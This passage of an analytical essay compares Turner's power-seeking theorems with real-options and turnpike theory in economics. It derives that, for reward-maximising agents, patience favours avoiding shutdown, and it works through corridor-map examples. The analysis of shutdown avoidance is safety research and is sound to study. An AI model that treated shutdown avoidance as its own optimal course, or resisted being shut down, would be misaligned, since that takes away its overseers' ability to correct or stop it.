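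The difference in POWER between the corridor and L behaves in a third way. It is h/3, so it shrinks along with the price, but it doesn't depend on γ:

| h | γ | Share going right (case 1) | Premium per step (cases 2 and 3) | Difference in POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 65% | 0.150 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 65% | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 58% | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 58% | 0.017 | 0.033 |

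POWER leaves out the corridor's own reward, but an agent deciding at the start must count the step it spends in the corridor, so it weights the final room by γ. The premium is therefore γ times the difference in POWER.

We can also scale up some reward functions and leave others alone. As Ramachandran and Amir point out, this doesn't change the best policy for any of them. If we triple every reward in a randomly chosen half of the reward functions, the share in case 1 stays at 65 per cent. In case 3, a single agent averages over all the functions, so the second room's value to an agent that goes right doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 per step.

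A large share can therefore accompany a small price. When h is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, 65 per cent of reward functions still favour going right, but an agent in case 2 would give up only 0.003 per step to keep both rooms. The four cases compare as follows, with the original rewards and any γ between 0 and 1:

| Case | Who is uncertain, and about what | When the uncertainty ends | What the number measures | Who would pay for a choice between A and B |
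|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An observer, about each agent's reward function | Each agent knows its reward from the start | 1/2 + γ/6 is the share of reward functions that favour going right | No agent |
| 2 | The agent, about what A and B pay | In the corridor | 1/2 + γ/6 is the certain reward at L that would make the agent indifferent | The agent, up to γ/6 per step |
| 3 | The agent, about its own reward function | In the corridor | 1/2 + γ/6 is the certain reward at L that would make the agent indifferent | The agent, up to γ/6 per step |
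| 4 | The agent, about its own reward function | Never, or too late to matter | 1/2 is the certain reward at L that would make the agent indifferent | No agent |

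## Which effects of patience the two theories share

The term γ/6 has the same origin in all three cases of the corridor decision, although it is part of a share in case 1 and part of a price in cases 2 and 3. Having two rooms raises the average reward in the final room by 1/6, and this gain is multiplied by γ because the agent reaches that room one step later than it would have reached L. The firm in the factory example discounts its flexibility premium from 250 to 227 for the same reason.

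A longer delay weakens the effect in both theories. If the corridor takes ten steps instead of one, the term becomes γ¹⁰/6. At γ = 0.9, the share of agents going right in case 1 falls from 65 to 56 per cent, and the premium in case 2 falls from 0.15 to 0.06 per step. Raising γ to 0.99 returns both almost exactly to their one-step values, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90.

If the two directions take equally long, patience doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. Suppose the agent must also pass through a corridor to reach L, and neither corridor gives any reward. An agent in case 1 then compares γx with γ × max(a, b), so two thirds of agents go right at every γ between 0 and 1. An agent in case 2 compares γℓ with γ × 2/3, so it goes right whenever ℓ is below 2/3, however patient it is.

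This effect therefore meets the earlier test for a shared mechanism, but it isn't specific to options. If we replace A and B with a single room that always pays 2/3, the agent has nothing to choose in the corridor, yet the share and the price are still 1/2 + γ/6. If that room pays 1/3, both become 1/2 − γ/6, and patience favours L. Patience determines how much later rewards count, and options matter here because they raise the average later reward.

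The discount factor can also stand for the chance of surviving each step. Piunovskiy (2021) notes in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* that discounting is equivalent to a process that ends at a random time, with the same probability at every step. A 10 per cent chance per step that all rewards end has the same effect as a γ of 0.9. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm similarly adds the yearly risk of losing its opportunity to its discount rate.

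### Why patience favours avoiding shutdown

The two theories also share an effect that depends on the agent being able to stop later. Suppose the agent knows its reward function R and can enter a shutdown state in one step from every other state. It can never leave shutdown, where it receives reward d in every step. If continuing to avoid shutdown is optimal at one discount factor, it is also optimal at every higher one.

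The derivation below, written for this comparison, adapts a proof from *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009). The result is a special case of that paper's finding that a more patient agent continues in every state where a less patient one would.

Subtracting d from the reward in every state lowers every plan's total by the same amount, d/(1 − γ), so the ranking of plans doesn't change. Shutdown then gives zero reward forever, so it is equivalent to stopping with a final reward of zero.

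Next, take a plan that is optimal at γ and avoids shutdown on the next step. Let vₜ be its expected reward t steps from now, after the subtraction. Paths on which the agent has already shut down contribute zero. The part of the plan from step n onwards is worth

Tₙ = γⁿvₙ + γⁿ⁺¹vₙ₊₁ + …

None of these amounts can be negative. If Tₙ were negative, the agent could do better by following the plan up to step n − 1 and then shutting down.

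Now raise the discount factor to γ′. This multiplies the discounted reward at step t by wₜ = (γ′/γ)ᵗ, which grows with t. We can apply the growth in stages. Every reward from step 1 onwards gets the factor w₁, every reward from step 2 onwards gets an extra w₂ − w₁, and so on. The plan is therefore worth

w₁T₁ + (w₂ − w₁)T₂ + (w₃ − w₂)T₃ + …

Each term is a positive weight multiplied by an amount that isn't negative, so the total can't be negative. Following the old plan is at least as good as shutting down, and the more patient agent may have a better one.

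Suppose shutdown pays 0.5 per step. If the agent continues, it gets 0.4 in the next step and 0.7 in the step after, and then does best to shut down. Relative to shutdown, these rewards are −0.1 and 0.2. At γ = 0.4, continuing is worth −0.008, so the agent shuts down at once. At γ = 0.6, continuing is worth 0.012, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.072.

This result holds for each reward function separately, without assuming a distribution over reward functions or any symmetry in the environment. So under any distribution, the share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown on the next step is optimal never falls as γ rises, provided that shutdown remains available in every state.

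A theorem in Turner's dissertation addresses when an agent's best action can change with γ in a deterministic environment. The agent can switch from its greedy first move to another move only if the other move leads on to a state that the agent could not have reached one step after the greedy move. Shutdown leads only to itself, and here the agent could enter it after any first move. Greater patience therefore can't make the agent switch from its greedy move to shutdown.

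### What the shutdown result leaves open

A more patient agent may still shut down sooner because it chooses a different route, as in Quah and Strulovici's earlier counterexample. Suppose one route brings rewards of 2, 1 and 1 above the shutdown reward, another brings 1 and 4, and the agent does best to shut down after either. Discounted to the first step, the first route is worth 2.24 and the second 1.8 at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the first is worth 3.71 and the second 4.6. The less patient agent therefore takes the first route and runs for three steps, while the more patient agent takes the second and runs for two.

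The derivation also assumes that the agent will follow its plan. Without this assumption, a more patient agent can stop earlier, as an example from Quah and Strulovici shows. A project pays 1 now, costs 10 in the next period, and then returns slightly more than 10 in many small payments. An agent that always gives each period half the weight of the one before takes the 1 and then stops. A second agent starts with the same weights but will become perfectly patient after the first period. It refuses the project because it knows its future self would pay the 10 to collect later payments that its present self values very little.

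The usual result holds if patience changes in a more regular way, as in hyperbolic discounting, where people discount delays from the present more steeply than equal delays in the distant future. The issue does not arise in the power-seeking theorems, which assume a constant γ for each agent.

### When the agent can't go back

In the original corridor map, the agent can enter L only from the start, so the shutdown result doesn't apply. Suppose L pays 0.5, the corridor pays 0.9 and the better of A and B pays 0.2. Going right is worth

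0.9(1 − γ) + 0.2γ = 0.9 − 0.7γ,

which equals 0.5 at γ = 4/7. Below that value the agent goes right for the high reward in the corridor. Above it, the agent goes left because it would otherwise have to spend every later step in a poor room. Greater patience makes this agent commit to L sooner and give up the choice between A and B.

The proof fails because the agent can't leave when its remaining rewards turn negative. After we subtract 0.5, the corridor gives a reward of 0.4 and the final room gives −0.3 forever. If we add a route from the corridor to L, the reversal disappears, because the agent can collect 0.9 and then move to L, which is better than entering L at once for every γ below 1.

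This extra route also changes the share of reward functions that favour going right. With independent uniform rewards, the corridor pays more than L half the time, and going right is then always better because the agent can move to L afterwards. If the corridor pays less than L, the agent should go right only if a later room makes up the difference. This happens when x lies between c and (1 − γ)c + γ × max(a, b). The better room pays more than the corridor with probability 2/3, and by 3/8 on average when it does, so this range has an average length of γ × 2/3 × 3/8 = γ/4. The share going right is therefore

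1/2 + γ/4,

which rises from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

The original share of 1/2 + γ/6 is lower because it combines changes in both directions. As γ rises from zero, a share γ/4 of reward functions switches from left to right, while γ/12 switches from right to left:

| Discount factor | Switched from left to right | Switched from right to left | Share going right, L open only at the start | Share going right, L also open from the corridor |
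|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ → 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 22.5% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 72.5% |
| γ → 1 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |

The third column applies only when L is closed from the corridor. The total share rises even though patience has the opposite effect on some agents. Adding rooms beyond the corridor makes such agents rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The share that switches from right to left as γ approaches 1 is 1/12 with two rooms and 1/132 with ten.

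The limit of 3/4 also includes agents that only postpone L. A or B is the best permanent state for two thirds of reward functions. For another twelfth, L is the best permanent state but the corridor has a higher reward, so the agent visits the corridor first. If L is shutdown, these agents avoid it for one step and then enter it. An observer could not tell from the first move alone whether an agent intended to avoid shutdown permanently.

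### One-off costs in both theories

A patient firm may invest sooner than an impatient one when investing requires a lump-sum payment, because the impatient firm gains more by delaying the payment. The shutdown result excludes this kind of reversal because rewards in the power-seeking model arrive at every step, and subtracting the shutdown reward leaves no lump sum at the end.

An MDP can still represent a one-off cost as a state that the agent passes through once. Suppose an agent must spend one step on a clean-up that pays nothing before it can enter shutdown, which pays 0.5 per step. If it keeps working, it gets 0.4 per step. Shutting down is worth

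(1 − γ) × 0 + γ × 0.5 = 0.5γ,

so the agent should keep working if γ is below 0.8 and shut down if γ is higher. Greater patience now favours shutdown because the agent pays the clean-up cost once and benefits from the higher reward forever.

The firm with a lump-sum cost faces the same trade-off. The theories' results therefore differ here because the theories usually model costs differently. If both use ongoing payments and let the decision maker stop at any time without a one-off cost, patience favours continuing. If stopping requires an initial sacrifice, patience can favour stopping in either theory.

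### Extreme patience

The theories appear to disagree most when the decision maker hardly discounts the future at all. Consider the firm that can sign an unbreakable lease for c a year, with profits that have no drift and a volatility of 20 per cent. The table shows how high its yearly profit must be before it should sign, and the chance that a firm with a current profit of c will ever reach that level:

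| Discount rate | Profit required, as a multiple of c | Chance of ever signing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 | 38% |
| 1% | 3.7 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 4.6% |
| 0.01% | 202 | 0.5% |

The required multiple is roughly σ²/2ρ at very low discount rates, so a nearly perfectly patient firm will probably wait forever.

In the power-seeking theory, by contrast, as γ approaches 1, an agent heads for the state or cycle with the highest long-run average reward and stays there. In case 1, it reaches its best room within two steps and never uses another option. A very patient agent may avoid shutdown under most reward functions, but it does so to reach a particular destination it already prefers.

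The firm's endless waiting also depends on how profits move. In the lease model, profits have no upper limit, and each shock carries over into all later profits. Suppose instead that each year's profit is independently 1 or 3, with equal probability, and that the lease costs 1.5 a year. The firm sees this year's profit before deciding. If profit is 1, it should wait, because signing would lose it 0.5 this year and bring no later benefit that it couldn't get by waiting. If profit is 3, it should sign, because it gains 1.5 immediately and expects to gain 0.5 in every later year. At every discount rate, it signs in the first year that profit is 3, after an average wait of one year.

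World-state uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make a very patient firm wait forever. The power-seeking theorems use finite environments, in which rewards can't keep growing and an agent eventually settles into a recurring pattern. The two cases contrasted in the lease model differ both in what the decision maker knows and in the kind of world it faces.

### Turnpike theory as an alternative comparison

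Turner and colleagues compare their work with economics in a single sentence, which cites turnpike theory rather than real options. They describe turnpike theory as the study of how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. A turnpike is a toll road, and a driver on a long journey often does best to join one even if it isn't on the most direct route.

Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, trace the theory to work on economic growth by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow. In its classical form, a planner starts with one stock of capital and must finish with another after T periods. If T is large enough, the best path moves close to a particular steady state, stays there for most of the time, and leaves it only near the end. If x* is that steady state, then for any small distance ε there is a number T₀ such that

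‖xₜ − x*‖ ≤ ε for every t from T₀ to T − T₀.

T₀ doesn't depend on T, so a longer plan spends a larger share of its time near x*.

Suppose one planner wants as much food as possible after ten years, and another wants as much cloth as possible. Each starts with 100 machines, which can build more machines at a rate of 30 per cent a year. In the final year, a planner can use every machine to produce food or cloth. Although their goals differ, both planners should build machines for the first nine years, by which time they have about 1,060 each, and make different goods only in the last year.

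In one respect, turnpike theory is closer than the firm's decision to wait is to the claim that agents seek power: neither the turnpike planner nor the power-seeking agent is uncertain about its goal or expects to learn anything. In *Turnpike Theory*, which Turner and colleagues cite, McKenzie (1976) proves turnpike theorems for a growth model without uncertainty. Patience plays a similar role too. Kolokoltsov and Yang explain that, in the standard theorems for a planner who discounts an endless future, the best path approaches a steady state if the planner is patient enough, meaning that its discount factor is close enough to 1. Random shocks needn't change this. In one common version, the expected number of periods spent away from the steady state stays below a fixed limit, however long the plan lasts.

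Piunovskiy gives a version for finite MDPs, which allows a closer comparison. An agent collects a reward at every step until a fixed horizon, when it also receives a terminal reward that depends on its final state. If the horizon is long enough, the agent's early actions must be optimal for an infinite horizon, whatever the terminal reward.

The proof works backwards from the end, and each earlier step multiplies the effect of the terminal reward on the state values by at most γ. Let Δ be the smallest loss from choosing an action that isn't optimal with an infinite horizon. Once the remaining effect is less than Δ/2, it can't make such an action best. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, Δ is 0.1, and the terminal reward lies within the range of possible infinite-horizon values. The theorem then guarantees that every action taken with more than 51 steps left at γ = 0.9, or more than 757 at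 γ = 0.99, is also optimal with an infinite horizon. The bound is longer for the more patient agent because the effect of the terminal reward shrinks more slowly.

Piunovskiy's theorem varies only the terminal reward, while the power-seeking theorems vary the whole reward function. If an agent cares only about its final state, as in Tarsney's model, every action has the same infinite-horizon value of zero. Piunovskiy's theorem therefore rules nothing out for such agents, even though the claim that different final goals lead to similar early actions is especially interesting in their case.

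A turnpike is the best long-run pattern for a particular set of rewards, so it need not offer many options. If shutdown yields the most reward, the turnpike leads to shutdown. The theorems about recurrent state distributions compare such patterns across many agents with different reward functions. Turnpike theory helps explain why a very patient agent heads for one pattern and stays there, but not why more agents should prefer the side of the environment with more options.

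The planners with machines agree only because their machines can make either good. If machines could make only food, the planner who wanted cloth would have no reason to build them. The example depends on an assumption about the environment, just as the power-seeking theorems depend on one side of the environment containing a copy of the other.

### The case for treating the theories as one

In his dissertation, Turner defines the value of reward information, which links POWER directly to the flexibility premium. It is a state's average optimal value minus its optimal value under the average reward function. This difference is the flexibility premium for an agent that learns its reward function before choosing a policy.

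If every state has the same average reward m, substituting this definition into the formula for POWER gives

POWER(s, γ) = m + (1 − γ)/γ × value of reward information at s.

With uniform rewards, the corridor has a POWER of 1/2 + 1/6, and L has a POWER of 1/2 + 0. In a state with more POWER, an agent that didn't know its reward function would therefore gain more by learning it. Turner leaves open the question of when this information has little value. The earlier condition for a zero premium gives part of the answer, because the information has no value if a single policy is optimal under every reward function.

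The stopping theorem also covers both theories. It applies to a firm that knows its goal but not future prices, and to an agent that knows both its goal and its environment. The proof uses only the rewards an agent expects and its ability to stop later, so it doesn't matter where the agent's reward function came from. In both theories, the same mathematics can often show how patience affects the value of an open choice, or when an individual agent should stop.

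### The case for keeping them separate

The shutdown result applies to power-seeking agents, but it doesn't explain the main result of the power-seeking theorems. The shutdown result would hold even if the environment had only one path apart from shutdown, because the agent could still shut down later. In the corridor map without a route back to L, each extra room makes right-to-left reversals rarer, but they become impossible only if the agent can enter L later. The power-seeking theorems compare how many reward functions favour each action, and they apply even if the agent can never return to the option it rejected.

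Revealing the uncertain facts at the start separates the two theories more clearly. If the firm in the factory example learns today that next year's price will be 300, building now is worth 1,600 and waiting is worth 1,545, so it builds. If it learns the price will be 100, building now would lose 400, so it drops the project. Either way, it no longer has a reason to wait. Early information would also change the behaviour of an agent in case 3, which always goes right when it doesn't know its reward function. If it learned the function at the start, it would go right only as often as the agents in case 1.

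The same news would change nothing for the agents in case 1, whatever their discount factor, because they already know it. It would only improve an observer's predictions.
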